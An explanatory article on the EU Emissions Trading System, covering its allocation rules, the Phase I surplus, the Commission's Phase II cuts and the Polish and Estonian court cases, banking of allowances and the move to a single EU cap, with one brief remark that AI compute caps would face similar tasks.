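# How the EU Emissions Trading System reset its allocations and admitted newcomers, and what this shows for compute quotas

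## How the EU Emissions Trading System works and how its phases differ

The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) is a market in permits to emit greenhouse gases. It opened in January 2005 as the first large market of its kind, and it covers power stations, heavy industry, flights within Europe and, since 2024, shipping. EU law sets a total for the combined emissions of these sources and creates one permit, called an allowance, for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. Every operator must hand in one allowance for each tonne it emits. Operators may buy and sell allowances, so trading determines how much each of them emits within the total. This system is called cap and trade. The cap is the number of allowances that the law creates for a year or for a multi-year trading period, known as a phase.

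The EU has reset its emissions cap several times, and each time it had to make room for plants that did not exist when it set the previous one. Anyone capping AI compute, the processing work that goes into training and running AI systems, would face both tasks.

### Two plants under one cap

Suppose two plants each emit 100 tonnes a year. The government wants their joint emissions down to 160 tonnes, so it creates 160 allowances and gives 80 to each plant. Plant A can cut its emissions for €20 a tonne, perhaps by burning gas instead of coal. Plant B's process is harder to change, and each tonne it cuts costs €60. If the two could not trade, each would have to cut 20 tonnes, which would cost A €400 and B €1,200.

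Once they can trade, A has a reason to cut more than it must. Suppose it cuts 40 tonnes, at a cost of €800, and sells its 20 spare allowances to B for €40 each. The €800 from the sale covers the cost of all A's cuts. B spends €800 on allowances instead of €1,200 on cuts and goes on emitting 100 tonnes. Joint emissions are 160 tonnes with or without the trade, but the total cost of the cuts falls from €1,600 to €800. Any price between €20 and €60 would leave both plants better off than without the trade. In a market with thousands of plants, the cheapest cuts are made first, and the price settles near the cost of the last cut needed to meet the cap.

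The starting split of allowances affects who pays, but not where the cuts happen. If the government gives A 100 allowances and B only 60, A still cuts 40 tonnes, because each cut costs €20 and frees an allowance worth €40. A ends the year €800 in profit, and B pays €1,600, which is why firms and governments fight over the split. This holds only if a plant cannot change its share by what it does next. If a plant receives more free allowances for producing more, or loses them when it closes, the split also affects behaviour.

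A third plant, C, is now planned and would emit 20 tonnes. The cap is still 160. C can buy allowances from A or B, in which case one of them has to cut a further 20 tonnes. Alternatively, the government can give C allowances it set aside for newcomers at the start, as the EU has done through a new entrants' reserve.

The cap can also be too loose. Had the government created 210 allowances, neither plant would have had to cut anything, ten allowances would have had no use, and the price would have dropped towards zero. Over-allocation means handing out more allowances than plants would have needed even without a carbon price. Surplus is a broader term for any allowances in the market beyond those needed to cover emissions so far. If the cap is 160 and plant A finds a cheap way to cut 50 tonnes instead of 40, ten allowances also go unused, but because of real cuts. Counting unused allowances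 therefore doesn't show whether a surplus came from over-allocation or from real cuts.

The value of those ten allowances depends on whether their owner can keep them for a later year, which is called banking. If they expire at the end of the year, they are worth nothing. If the owner can bank them and expects a tighter cap later, they are worth holding. Banking therefore makes today's price depend on how scarce people expect allowances to be years from now.

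### The yearly cycle

A cement plant's 2025 emissions illustrate the calendar. The plant counts its emissions according to a monitoring plan approved by its national authority. Most plants calculate them from the fuel they burn and the raw materials they process, though some measure the gas in the chimney. By 30 June 2025, the authority had to transfer the plant's free allowances for the year to its account in the Union Registry, the electronic ledger that records who holds each allowance. Throughout the year, the plant could buy more at auction or from other holders.

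By 31 March 2026 the plant had to report its 2025 emissions and have an independent verifier check the figure. By 30 September 2026 it had to surrender one allowance for each tonne of these verified emissions, and nobody can use those allowances again. Until 2023 the deadlines were earlier, at the end of February for free allowances and the end of April for surrender. Governments can also issue free allowances late. At the end of August 2026 the market was still waiting for that year's free allowances, according to S&P Global's *EU carbon prices retreat from one-month highs as market awaits 2026 allocations* (2026).

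An operator that surrenders too few allowances pays a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne, an amount that has risen with inflation since 2013. The penalty was €40 in Phase I. The operator must also surrender the missing allowances the following year. At a market price of €80, a plant that falls 1,000 tonnes short pays at least €100,000 in penalties and then about €80,000 for the allowances. Because the operator would still have to buy the allowances even if they cost €150, the penalty does not cap their price.

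Two details of the calendar matter for the resets between phases. First, free allowances for a new year normally arrive before the surrender deadline for the old one, so a plant can cover last year's shortfall from this year's allocation, unless a new phase has begun, because an allowance from a new phase cannot cover emissions from the phase before. Second, the Commission, the EU's executive, publishes the verified emissions figures for all plants together each spring, and until then traders can only estimate how many allowances the plants need.

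### Free allowances and auctions

Governments can give allowances away or sell them, and the EU has used two rules for allocating the free ones. Under the older rule, called grandfathering, plants receive allowances in proportion to their own past emissions. Under the newer rule, they receive a fixed number per unit of product, called a benchmark, which the EU sets from the most efficient plants in each industry.

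Grandfathering and benchmarking give the same plants different allocations. Suppose two plants each make a million tonnes of the same product a year, and the modern one emits 700,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide while the old one emits 900,000. Grandfathering at 90% of past emissions gives the modern plant 630,000 allowances and the old one 810,000, so the dirtier plant receives more. A benchmark of 0.7 allowances per tonne of product gives each plant 700,000. That covers the modern plant's emissions, but the old one must buy another 200,000 allowances or cut its emissions. A benchmark also works for a new plant, which has a product and a capacity but no past emissions on which to base a grandfathered share.

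The rules multiply a benchmark by a plant's production figure, called its activity level. The choice of year for that figure determines how a growing or shrinking plant fares. EU law also gives more free allowances to industries at risk of carbon leakage, the shift of production to places without a comparable carbon price, than to other industries.

Using a free allowance has a cost, because the owner could have sold it instead. In the first two phases, power companies therefore added the market value of their allowances to the price of electricity, even though they had received most of them free, and kept the extra revenue. Since 2013 they have had to buy nearly all their allowances, with exceptions in some poorer member states.

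Plants that need to buy allowances get them at auction or from someone who bought them there. Bidders state a quantity and a price, and all the winners pay the same clearing price. Few plants bid for themselves. The EU held 213 auctions in 2025 with an average of 24 participants, and ten bidders took almost 90% of the allowances, according to *EU carbon markets 2026* (2026), the yearly report of ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Firms with no emissions of their own to cover bought 77%. Many of these firms belong to a company with plants in the system or act on behalf of one. Smaller operators often lack the staff to bid or need allowances too rarely to bother.

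### The four phases

The EU has run the system in four phases, and the Commission has proposed a fifth for 2031–2040. The EU has set a new cap for each new phase and has usually changed the rules for sharing it out.

| Phase | Years | Who set the cap | Main way of allocating | Did unused allowances carry over? | Price range per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2005–2007 | Member states, each for its own plants, subject to Commission approval | Free, mostly by grandfathering | In practice, no | Almost €0 to about €30 |
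| II | 2008–2012 | Member states, with much stricter Commission review | About 90% free, mostly by grandfathering | Yes, into Phase III | About €6 to €29 |
| III | 2013–2020 | The EU, as a single cap | Auctions for 57%; benchmarks for most of the rest | Yes, into Phase IV | About €3 to €33 |
| IV | 2021–2030 | The EU, as a single cap | Auctions for about 57%; benchmarks for most of the rest | Phase still running; its allowances do not expire | About €32 to €106 so far |

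The largest change came in 2013. Before then, the cap was the sum of what member states had planned for their own plants in their national allocation plans. Since then, the whole system has had a single cap that falls by a set amount every year, and auctions have replaced free allocation as the main way of distributing allowances.

Prices have varied much more than the caps. An allowance cost about €30 in April 2006, just before the first verified figures showed that plants held more allowances than they needed to cover their emissions. The price then collapsed, and because Phase I allowances were of no use after 2007, it fell to a few cents by the end of that year. The lowest value since 2005 in the daily series from the data service Trading Economics is €0.01. Phase II began with prices above €20. A surplus built up after the 2008 recession, and from 2012 to 2017 an allowance mostly cost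 less than €10.

The recovery started around the time of a 2018 reform that strengthened the Market Stability Reserve, which holds allowances back from auction when the surplus is large. The price was around €25 by 2019 and above €80 at the end of 2021. It can still drop quickly. Between 23 February and 7 March 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, it fell from €95 to €58, partly because investors sold allowances to cover losses in other energy markets. The record in the Trading Economics series is €105.73, from early 2023.

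### Price and coverage in late 2026

According to ESMA, the average allowance price fell from €83 in 2023 to €65 in 2024, then rose to €74 in 2025. The regulator attributes the 2025 rise mainly to traders bidding up the price because they expected a tighter cap and smaller auctions in 2026. The price reached €90 in January 2026 but had fallen 29% to €64 by March, while conflict in the Middle East pushed up energy prices and traders waited for the Commission's review of the system's rules.

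The price has since recovered most of that loss. Policy developments drove a relief rally over the summer, according to RiEnergia, an Italian energy publication, and on 7 September the price was €84.93, the latest figure in Trading Economics' *EU Carbon Permits Hits 4-week High* (2026). Expectations about what legislators would decide contributed much to the price swings of 2026. A plant owner deciding whether to rebuild a furnace therefore has to guess at future law as well as fuel prices.

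The system now covers more than 10,000 installations, along with airlines and shipping companies, in the 27 EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. These emitters account for about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. Britain took part until the end of 2020 and then set up its own system. Small plants are excluded, and the general threshold for those that burn fuel is 20 megawatts of heat input.

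ESMA reports that governments gave out 492 million allowances for free in 2025 and auctioned 589 million, so a little under half were free. The auctions raised €43.2 billion. At the end of the year, the official surplus of allowances outside the reserve was 1,023 million, down 11% from a year earlier but still close to a full year's emissions. Trading volume was far larger, at 13.8 billion tonnes' worth of allowances in 2025. Most of it was in futures, which are contracts that set a price now for allowances delivered later. Plants use them to lock in their costs, and banks and investment firms account for more than 60% of the volume.

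Emissions from the covered sources are now about half their 2005 level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market cuts emissions more, but fossil fuel use rises*, and the target for 2030 is a 62% cut. Recession, subsidies for wind and solar power, and the carbon price have all contributed to the fall so far. Emissions fell slowly in 2025. The European Commission's first count, in April 2026, showed a drop of 1.3% from the year before, and its *Climate Action Progress Report 2026* (2026), published in November, puts the drop at 2%.

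A second market, ETS2, is due to start in 2028 for fuel burned in road transport and buildings. Fuel suppliers will have to surrender allowances, all of which will be auctioned, and allowances from one market will not be valid in the other.

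## National allocation plans and the single EU cap that replaced them

Until 2013 the EU's cap was the sum of the totals in the national allocation plans. The 2003 directive that founded the system gave governments until 31 March 2004 to publish their plans for Phase I. The directive's text appears in the Court of First Instance's judgment in *Republic of Poland v Commission of the European Communities* (2009). Each plan had to state the total number of allowances and how the government meant to divide them, and it had to meet a list of criteria. The most important criterion tied the total to the state's target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for industrial countries. It also barred a government from issuing more allowances than strict application of the criteria was likely to require. The Commission had three months to reject a plan, or any part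 of it, for breaking the criteria.

### Plans without a baseline

Governments had no reliable record of what the plants emitted, so they asked the firms for figures. National inventories covered whole economies, but the new system covered only 30% to 70% of each state's carbon dioxide emissions, and before 2005 nobody had a reason to count that part separately.

Ellerman and Buchner (2006), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, describe the collection of firms' emissions data as hurried and largely voluntary. Firms knew that their allowances would depend on the figures they submitted, so they had a reason to resolve any doubt in favour of higher emissions. Officials provided some check by comparing the figures with other information they held, as did firms that did not want competitors to get away with inflated claims. Ellerman and Buchner think the bias was real but warn against exaggerating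 it. They expect it was worst in the eastern member states, where historical data were poor and industry was changing so fast that governments relied more on forecasts.

Every government then had to forecast its plants' emissions for 2005–2007 from figures that were a few years old. Suppose firms report average emissions of 100 million tonnes for 2001–2003. The government expects growth of 2% a year, which gives about 108 million tonnes by 2006. It subtracts 1% to require a small cut and issues 107 million allowances. If the firms' figures were 4% too high and emissions grow by only 1% a year, the plants need about 100 million allowances, and seven million are left over even though no plant has cut its emissions.

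Errors of that size were enough to decide the outcome, because the intended cuts were so small. Grubb and Neuhoff (2006), in *Allocation and Competitiveness in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, put the Phase I cutback at about 1% of projected needs. The American market in sulphur dioxide permits, the main precedent, had required emissions to fall by more than half from historical levels. Grubb and Neuhoff add that both theory and past evidence indicate that allocations based on projections tend to be too high.

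After setting a total, most governments divided it among plants. All 25 used grandfathering, but Kettner, Köppl and colleagues (2007), in *Stringency and Distribution in the EU Emissions Trading Scheme*, found that the details differed widely. The base period ran from one year in some states to ten in others. Some governments let a plant leave out its lowest year, so a plant that had emitted 80,000, 100,000 and 120,000 tonnes would have a baseline of 110,000 tonnes instead of 100,000. Some also multiplied the result by a growth factor for the industry. Only Denmark, Hungary, Lithuania and Ireland planned to auction any allowances, and Denmark's share was the largest at 5%. Every government also held back some allowances for new plants.

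The Commission's review took more than a year and ended on 20 June 2005, when it approved the Greek plan almost six months after the market had opened. According to Ellerman and Buchner, the Commission cut 290 million allowances from the Phase I plans, or nearly 100 million a year. It also refused to let governments change a plant's allocation during the phase once they had seen its emissions. Mondo Visione's *Emissions trading* reports that Greece had to drop a clause allowing such changes before its plan could pass. The Commission reasoned that an official can't reliably tell why a plant emitted less than expected. If the plant had invested in cleaner equipment, taking back its spare allowances would punish it for doing so.

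The Commission could not compare the plans with measured emissions because none existed. It could find a forecast implausible, but it had no better starting figure to replace it with.

### Why generosity paid

A plant could sell an allowance anywhere in the EU, whichever government had issued it. If a state's plants emit 100 million of the system's 2 billion tonnes and the price is €20, issuing five million extra allowances gives its firms an asset worth €100 million. Total supply grows by only 0.25%, so the price hardly moves. But if every government does the same in proportion, supply grows by 5%, several times the 1% cutback, and allowances are no longer scarce.

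A government that issued fewer allowances on its own could not have prevented this. As long as the price stayed above zero, its plants would have bought allowances from plants in more generous states. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, though all would prefer that nobody defected.

Grubb and Neuhoff estimated that a year's allowances were worth €22 billion to €66 billion at prices of €10 to €30 each, and firms lobbied governments intensely over them. They believe competition within Europe mattered far more than competition from outside it, though much of the public argument was about outside competition, because many of these firms traded mostly with other member states, and a rival across the border with a larger free allocation had more cash.

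The Kyoto targets should have discouraged governments from allocating allowances generously. If a government with a binding national limit gives its industry more allowances, it has to get matching cuts from drivers and households or buy emission credits abroad with public money. But the limits applied only from 2008, and most of the new eastern member states were already far below theirs because their industrial emissions had collapsed in the 1990s. Their governments could be generous and still meet their targets.

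### The first verified figures

On Monday 24 April 2006 an allowance closed at €29.20. The next day the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less in 2005 than their allocations allowed, and the price fell by about 10%. France and the Belgian region of Wallonia then reported surpluses, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By Friday the price had fallen 54% from Monday's close, to €13.35.

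The Commission published the full figures on 15 May. They covered 21 states, because the registries of Poland, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta were not yet working. Governments had allocated an average of 1,829.5 million allowances a year to existing plants and set aside another 73.4 million, mainly for new plants and auctions. The plants had emitted 1,785.3 million tonnes, according to the announcement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *EU Emissions Trading Scheme Delivers First Verified Emissions Data For Installations* (2006). So plants had about 44 million more allowances than they needed for the year, or almost 118 million more if the set-aside allowances are included.

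Poland's figures made the surplus larger. By the end of October, Ellerman and Buchner had data for 23 states, where plants had received 2,088 million allowances for 2005 and emitted 2,007 million tonnes. The surplus was 81 million allowances, or 3.9% of those received, and it roughly doubled when they included the reserves that governments had not yet handed out.

Traders had known the number of allowances since mid-2005, so only the emissions figures surprised them. Grubb and Neuhoff show that even in spring 2006 a leading market-data firm was badly wrong about emissions in 2005. High gas prices had been pushing power companies back towards coal, and traders expected that to keep demand for allowances strong. After the correction, the price held at around €15 until late September, and in 2007 it fell to a few cents.

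The surplus was spread very unevenly. Six states were short of allowances: Britain by 36 million, Spain by 11 million, Italy by 9.5 million, and Ireland, Austria and Greece by much less. Poland had about 30 million to spare, Germany 21 million, France 19 million and the Czech Republic 14.5 million. Lithuania's plants needed less than half of what they had received. At €20 each, Britain's missing allowances would have cost about €730 million, though its plants could also cover part of the gap from their 2006 allocation. Ellerman and Buchner point out that expensive gas or unexpectedly high output, rather than a strict government, may have caused some of Britain's shortage.

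Power stations bore nearly all the shortage of allowances, while other industries had more than enough. *The EU Emissions Trading Scheme in numbers* (Graichen and Graichen, 2007) found that combustion plants, the category that includes power stations, were short by an average of 0.4% over 2005 and 2006, while the other industries together had an average surplus of 11%. The surplus was 18% for steel and ceramics and 19% for paper. In the 15 older member states, the power sector was short by 63 million allowances in 2005 alone. This looks deliberate. Power companies face little foreign competition and can pass the carbon price on to customers, so a government that had to leave some sector short took the least risk by choosing power.

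### Telling over-allocation from abatement

Real emissions cuts can also leave allowances unused, so the surplus in the May figures did not by itself prove that governments had let industry pollute for free. Environmental groups nonetheless took the figures as proof, as Bianchi (2006) reported in *Carbon Trading Scheme Challenged*.

Ellerman and Buchner looked for signs of over-allocation in how the surplus was spread among a state's plants. Even under a fair and demanding plan, some plants will be long, meaning they hold more allowances than they need, because they can cut emissions cheaply or have had a poor year for sales. Others will be short of allowances. If hardly any plant in a state is short, it is more likely that the government gave too many allowances to everyone.

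Their net ratio measures this. A state's gross long position is the total of spare allowances across its long plants, and its gross short position is the total shortfall across its short plants. The difference between the two is the state's net position. For a state with an overall surplus, the ratio is the net position divided by the gross long position. For a state with an overall shortage, it is the net position divided by the gross short position, with a minus sign. The ratio ranges from −1, when no plant is long, to +1, when no plant is short.

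The table applies the measure to seven states, using Ellerman and Buchner's figures for 2005 in millions of allowances.

| State | Spare allowances at long plants | Shortfall at short plants | Net position | Net ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 6.9 | 0.0 | +6.9 | +1.00 |
| Czech Republic | 14.6 | 0.2 | +14.5 | +0.99 |
| Denmark | 11.0 | 0.1 | +10.8 | +0.99 |
| France | 23.4 | 4.2 | +19.1 | +0.82 |
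| Germany | 46.2 | 25.3 | +20.9 | +0.45 |
| Spain | 24.1 | 34.8 | −10.8 | −0.31 |
| Britain | 14.5 | 50.9 | −36.4 | −0.72 |

Germany's surplus was larger than France's, but many German plants were short of allowances, so the ratio gives much weaker grounds for suspecting over-allocation there. Ellerman and Buchner set a tentative threshold of +0.6 for the ratio. Eleven states, which had issued 71% of all allowances, fell below it. The other states had issued 29%, and their plants needed allowances equal to about 24% of the EU total. The difference, 5% of the EU total or about 100 million allowances, is the estimate of over-allocation in 2005. For these states, it is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it assumes that none of their surplus came from real emissions cuts or unusual conditions.

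Denmark shows how the measure can mislead. Its ratio was almost +1, but its government had issued 40% of the three-year total in 2005, which alone accounts for more than half of the Danish surplus. Weather explains much of the rest. Heavy rain in 2005 filled Scandinavia's hydroelectric reservoirs, so Danish and Finnish power stations that burn fuel ran less. Graichen and Graichen found that the same group of plants was short of allowances in the dry year that followed. Anything that affects all of a state's plants at once pushes the ratio towards one end of its range, whether or not the plan was generous. Ellerman and Buchner accept this, and presume that a high ratio means a generous plan unless other evidence shows otherwise.

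To measure abatement, meaning real cuts, Ellerman and Buchner estimated what plants would have emitted without a carbon price. They took the firms' own baseline figures, added growth of 1% to 2% a year from 2002, and got 2.14 to 2.21 billion tonnes for 2005. Actual emissions were 130 to 200 million tonnes lower, but firms had reason to inflate their baseline figures. A separate state-by-state calculation gave cuts of 144 million tonnes, which would disappear if the baseline were about 6% too high. Ellerman and Buchner thought a bias that large unlikely and settled on a range of 50 to 200 million tonnes. *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, 2009) later used a statistical model of past industrial emissions and also found both over-allocation and abatement in Phase I.

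So the surplus had two causes, and the data could not show exactly how much each contributed. This mattered less for the next reset, because the Commission now had a measured figure for 2005 emissions, whatever had produced them.

### Resetting the cap for Phase II

Governments had until 30 June 2006 to submit their plans for Phase II, about six weeks after the 2005 emissions data came out. Neuhoff, Ferrario and colleagues (2006), in *Emission projections 2008-2012 versus NAPs II*, added up the plans, filled the gaps for states that had not yet published one, and got 2,178 million allowances a year including reserves. Verified emissions in 2005 had been about 2,013 million tonnes, and the plans brought in further installations that emitted some 63 million. The proposed cap was therefore about 5% above this combined total. Rogge, Schleich and Betz (2006), in *An Early Assessment of National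 Allocation Plans for Phase 2*, worked from only 18 plans and arrived at a total slightly below 2005 emissions. The older member states proposed allocations about 10% below their projected emissions on average, while the newer ones proposed over 20% more allowances than their projections called for.

Neuhoff and colleagues then asked whether such a cap would leave any scarcity. They ran 24 scenarios, combining four sets of fuel prices, three rates of economic growth and two models of industry outside the power sector. In about one scenario in five, plants would emit less than the cap even if carbon cost nothing. The paper's abstract puts the chance of such a "dead market" at 15%. With 100 million offset credits a year from projects abroad, half the scenarios ended in surplus, and with 200 million, 80% did. These shares are not quite probabilities, since nobody knows that the 24 scenarios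 are equally likely. Neuhoff and colleagues suspected that they had understated the risk of a surplus, because such models had a record of predicting emissions growth that never came. They advised cutting the total by a couple of hundred million allowances a year.

The Commission had already announced on 15 May 2006 that it would judge the plans against the 2005 data. Its method appears in the European Commission's *Assessment of national allocation plans* (2006), and the core of it is one line of arithmetic:

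Highest acceptable yearly cap = verified 2005 emissions × economic growth to 2010 × change in carbon intensity to 2010 + emissions of newly covered plants

Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. If a state's plants emitted 100 million tonnes in 2005, and the Commission expects its economy to grow by 15% and its carbon intensity to fall by 15% by 2010, its limit is 100 × 1.15 × 0.85, or about 98 million tonnes. Newly covered plants that emit 3 million tonnes raise the limit to 101 million. A government that had asked for 115 million would have to cut its request by 14 million.

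The growth rates ranged from 9.6% for Germany to 50% for Latvia. The Commission estimated carbon intensity with PRIMES, an energy model run by experts at the University of Athens, and assumed an extra improvement of 0.5% a year because of new efficiency policies and rising energy costs. It could also lower a state's cap further if the state was off course for its Kyoto target. For example, if a government planned to close the gap by buying 10 million tonnes of foreign credits a year but had set aside no budget for them, and its plants produced 40% of national emissions, the Commission cut the cap by 4 million tonnes.

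Basing allocations on a single year is risky, as Denmark's rain had shown. The Commission replied that good and bad luck roughly cancel out across a state's plants, that EU energy use had been almost the same in 2004 and 2005, and that it would correct for exceptional cases. Grubb and Neuhoff worried that a reset based on recent emissions would reward firms for polluting if they came to believe that high emissions now would bring a larger allocation later. This danger was small for 2005, which was over before the Commission announced its choice, but greater for any later reset that firms could anticipate.

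The Commission also rejected promises that governments had made in Phase I about later phases. Some governments had guaranteed plants generous free allocations for years ahead, in one example until 2020. The Commission held that these guarantees favoured those plants over existing competitors and encouraged investment in carbon-intensive production.

The European Commission issued its first ten decisions in November 2006, cutting the proposed totals by almost 7%, to a level 7% below 2005 emissions, according to its *Emissions trading* (2006). It made deeper cuts in later decisions. Estonia had asked for about 24.4 million allowances a year, though its plants had emitted 12.6 million tonnes in 2005. The Commission allowed 12.7 million, a cut of 47.8%, as reported in Agence Europe's *Commission gives conditional approval to Estonia's national CO² allocation plan* (2007). Poland had asked for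 284.6 million, about 40% more than its plants had emitted, and got 208.5 million. Bulgaria, which had joined the EU in January 2007, had its request cut by 37.4% in the last decision, that October.

The European Commission cut every country's proposed total except those of Denmark, France, Slovenia and Britain. Graichen and Graichen calculated that the average cut was 10.5%, and the Commission's *Emissions trading* (2007) gave the final cap as 2.08 billion allowances a year. A 2008 document from the files of the Council of the European Union puts the approved totals 6.5% below verified 2005 emissions. That comparison leaves out offset credits, which allowed plants to emit more than the cap.

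The governments therefore behaved in much the same way in both phases, and the Phase II cap was tighter only because the Commission could now compare their forecasts with measured emissions. The same Council document acknowledges that the problems of the first plans recurred in most of the second.

### Poland and Estonia in court

Poland sued the Commission in May 2007, and Estonia brought a similar case. Hungary, Lithuania and Slovakia intervened on Poland's side and Britain on the Commission's. Over the five years of Phase II, Poland stood to gain or lose 380 million allowances, worth about €5.7 billion at €15 each.

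Poland disputed both the numbers and the Commission's right to impose them. It had based its plan on emissions from several years and on forecasts for each industry. The Commission had discarded the years before 2005 because no independent verifier had checked them. Poland answered that it had reported the same data under the UN climate convention, and that the Commission had reviewed those reports without objecting. It also said that the Commission had ignored newer growth forecasts that it already had. Above all, Poland argued that the directive allowed the Commission to check national plans, not to write its own.

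In its defence, the Commission argued that equal treatment required it to judge all 27 plans by one method and one set of data, even if some figures were slightly out of date. The newer growth forecasts covered only seven states. Without a common method, it said, surpluses would build up and the market could collapse again, as it had in Phase I. Britain added that nobody could sensibly judge Poland's request without looking at other states' requests.

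On 23 September 2009 the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, annulled the Commission's decision. It held that under the directive only a member state could draw up a plan and decide the total. The Commission could compare a plan with its own model, reject a plan that broke the criteria, and suggest changes, but it could not replace a state's data with its own from the outset or set a ceiling. The principle of equal treatment did not justify the Commission's decision, because it cannot transfer to the Commission a power that the legislature has given to the states.

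The judges also found the decision's reasoning inadequate. The Commission had written only that it could not rule out that Poland's earlier figures overstated emissions, without saying which figures were unreliable or why. The court held that even a well-founded fear of a market collapse could not justify a decision that the Commission had no power to take. Estonia won its case on the same day, according to InforMEA's *Republic of Estonia v. Commission of the European Communities* (2009).

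The court's reading of the law is hard to fault, since the directive plainly said that each member state "shall decide upon the total quantity of allowances". But it was close to unworkable as a way of running a common market. Poland and Estonia had together originally requested 88 million more allowances a year than the Commission approved, or over 4% of the EU-wide cap. Restoring them would have undone most of the 6.5% cut, and other states whose totals the Commission had reduced by the same method would have had reason to question their own reductions.

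Allowance prices fell after the rulings, according to Mondaq's *EU Court Annuls Commission's Decision on Poland and Estonia NAPs*. However, the rulings had no immediate effect on supply. The European Commission pointed out that annulling its decisions did not approve the original plans, so neither country could issue extra allowances until the Commission had made new decisions. The Commission appealed, and the European Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in the Polish case on 29 March 2012, nine months before Phase II ended.

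### One cap from 2013

The EU had already changed the law for the next phase by the time of the 2009 rulings. Governments and the European Parliament agreed in December 2008 to abolish national totals from 2013, and the revised directive followed in 2009. It set a single quantity of allowances for the whole system and fixed how that quantity would fall each year. The Commission only had to calculate the quantity and publish it by 30 June 2010, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive.

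The single EU cap was based on the average yearly number of allowances under the Phase II plans, 2,032,998,912. The directive subtracted 1.74% of that average, about 35.4 million allowances, for each year after 2010, the midpoint of Phase II. After three subtractions, the cap for 2013 was just under 1.927 billion, according to EUbusiness, before an increase for industries that joined the system that year.

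The calculation of the single cap started from the allowances governments had issued and used no emissions figure, unlike the Phase II reset, which had started from what plants emitted in 2005. If the Commission had approved the original national plans, the cap would have been higher at the start and in every later year.

Common rules also replaced national ones for dividing the allowances. Governments still compiled lists of their plants, but they now had to calculate free allocations from EU-wide benchmarks. A government's choice of base period could no longer give a steelworks more allowances than an identical one across the border. Governments gave up a tool they had used freely in both earlier phases to help particular firms.

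In return, national governments received the revenue from much larger auctions, starting in 2013. The old directive had let a government auction at most 10% of its Phase II allowances, and most had sold far less or none. Most of the allowances for auction now went to states in proportion to their verified emissions in the system's first years, so submitting an inflated plan had not earned a government a larger share. Poorer states received an extra portion, which helped to win their consent.

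The single cap also ended the dilemma that had led each government to allocate generously. No government could now add to the supply of allowances on its own, and a strict government's plants no longer had to buy allowances from plants that a laxer government had supplied generously. Governments still bargained, but they did so in the negotiations over the directive, where a government that wanted a looser cap had to persuade other governments and the Parliament to loosen it for everyone.

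## What happens to unused allowances when a phase ends

When the surplus became known in April 2006, Phase I had 20 months left to run. The value of the spare allowances depended largely on whether their owners could use them after 2007.

### How carry-over ties today's price to later ones

Suppose an allowance costs €20 today, traders expect it to cost €30 in two years, and borrowing money costs 5% a year. A trader who buys one now and keeps it for two years will have spent €22.05, including interest, and expects to make almost €8. Other traders do the same, which pushes today's price up until the profit disappears, at about €27. If the government announces a tighter cap for later years, the price rises immediately, which gives plants a reason to cut emissions before the cap tightens.

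A plant that borrows uses a future allowance to cover emissions it has already produced. If allowances cost €35 today and traders still expect €30 in two years, a plant that can borrow will do so instead of buying, which pulls today's price down. Borrowing therefore limits how far today's price can rise above the expected future price, just as banking limits how far it can fall below. Where a market allows both without limit, the price should rise at about the rate of interest. The economist Harold Hotelling derived this rule in 1931 for exhaustible resources such as oil.

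Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European carbon prices and banking restrictions*, use a version of the rule with two additions:

Expected price next year = today's price × (1 + interest rate + risk premium) − convenience yield

The risk premium is the extra return investors want for holding an asset whose price may fall. The convenience yield is the benefit a plant gets from having spare allowances in case it emits more than planned. With a price of €20, an interest rate of 4%, a risk premium of 2% and a convenience yield of €0.20, the expected price next year is €21.

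According to *Cross Border Trading and Borrowing in the EU ETS*, few emissions markets have let firms borrow from future years' allowances, because regulators fear that firms will put off their cuts and then fail to comply. The EU allowed borrowing within a phase. Under *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003), each year's free allowances arrived two months before the surrender deadline for the previous year, so a plant could use them to cover the previous year's emissions. But a plant could not use its 2008 allowances for its 2007 emissions, because the 2008 allowances belonged to Phase II.

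### The last surrender date of a phase

Without carry-over, the price at the end of a phase depends almost entirely on whether there are too many allowances or too few. Suppose plants hold 100 million allowances for the last year of a phase and emit 98 million tonnes. The two million allowances left over are about to expire, so their owners will take any price above zero. Competition among them drives the price to almost nothing, even if an allowance for the next phase costs €20.

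If the plants have emitted 102 million tonnes, some of them cannot comply. Each missing allowance costs a plant the €40 Phase I penalty, plus €20 for the allowance it still owes. A plant that is short will therefore pay up to €60 for an allowance, and perhaps more, because governments also had to publish the names of operators that surrendered too few.

| Outcome at the last surrender date | No carry-over | Banking only | Banking and borrowing |
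|---|---|---|---|
| Two million allowances left over | About €0 | About €20 | About €20 |
| Two million allowances short | Up to €60 | Up to €60 | About €20 |

A 4% difference in emissions thus moves the price from zero to €60. Before the last date, nobody knows whether there will be a shortage, so the price depends on how likely traders think one is. If they put the chance at one in four, an allowance is worth about a quarter of €60, or €15.

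The economists Ellerman and Parsons turned this reasoning around to read the odds from market prices:

Probability of shortage = price of a December 2007 contract ÷ (€40 + price of a December 2008 contract)

With the 2007 contract at €15 and the 2008 contract at €20, the implied probability is 25%. If the 2007 contract falls to €1, the probability drops below 2%. The formula ignores interest and assumes traders do not mind risk, so it gives only a rough figure.

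### Why Phase I allowances expired

The 2003 directive let each government decide whether unused Phase I allowances could carry over into Phase II. Four months into Phase II, national authorities had to cancel all remaining Phase I allowances. Governments could then give the owners Phase II allowances in exchange ("may"), but after every later phase they had to do so ("shall"). A recital reproduced by Lexploria let a government limit the exchange to allowances corresponding to emission cuts made on its own territory.

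When the market opened in 2005, every government except those of France and Poland had decided against letting plants carry unused allowances into Phase II. Alberola and Chevallier give the Kyoto targets as the main reason. If plants had carried over ten million allowances and used them, their country would have needed ten million tonnes of extra cuts elsewhere, or as many foreign credits, to meet its target. Governments also had to write their Phase II plans in 2006, before they could know how many allowances would be left at the end of 2007.

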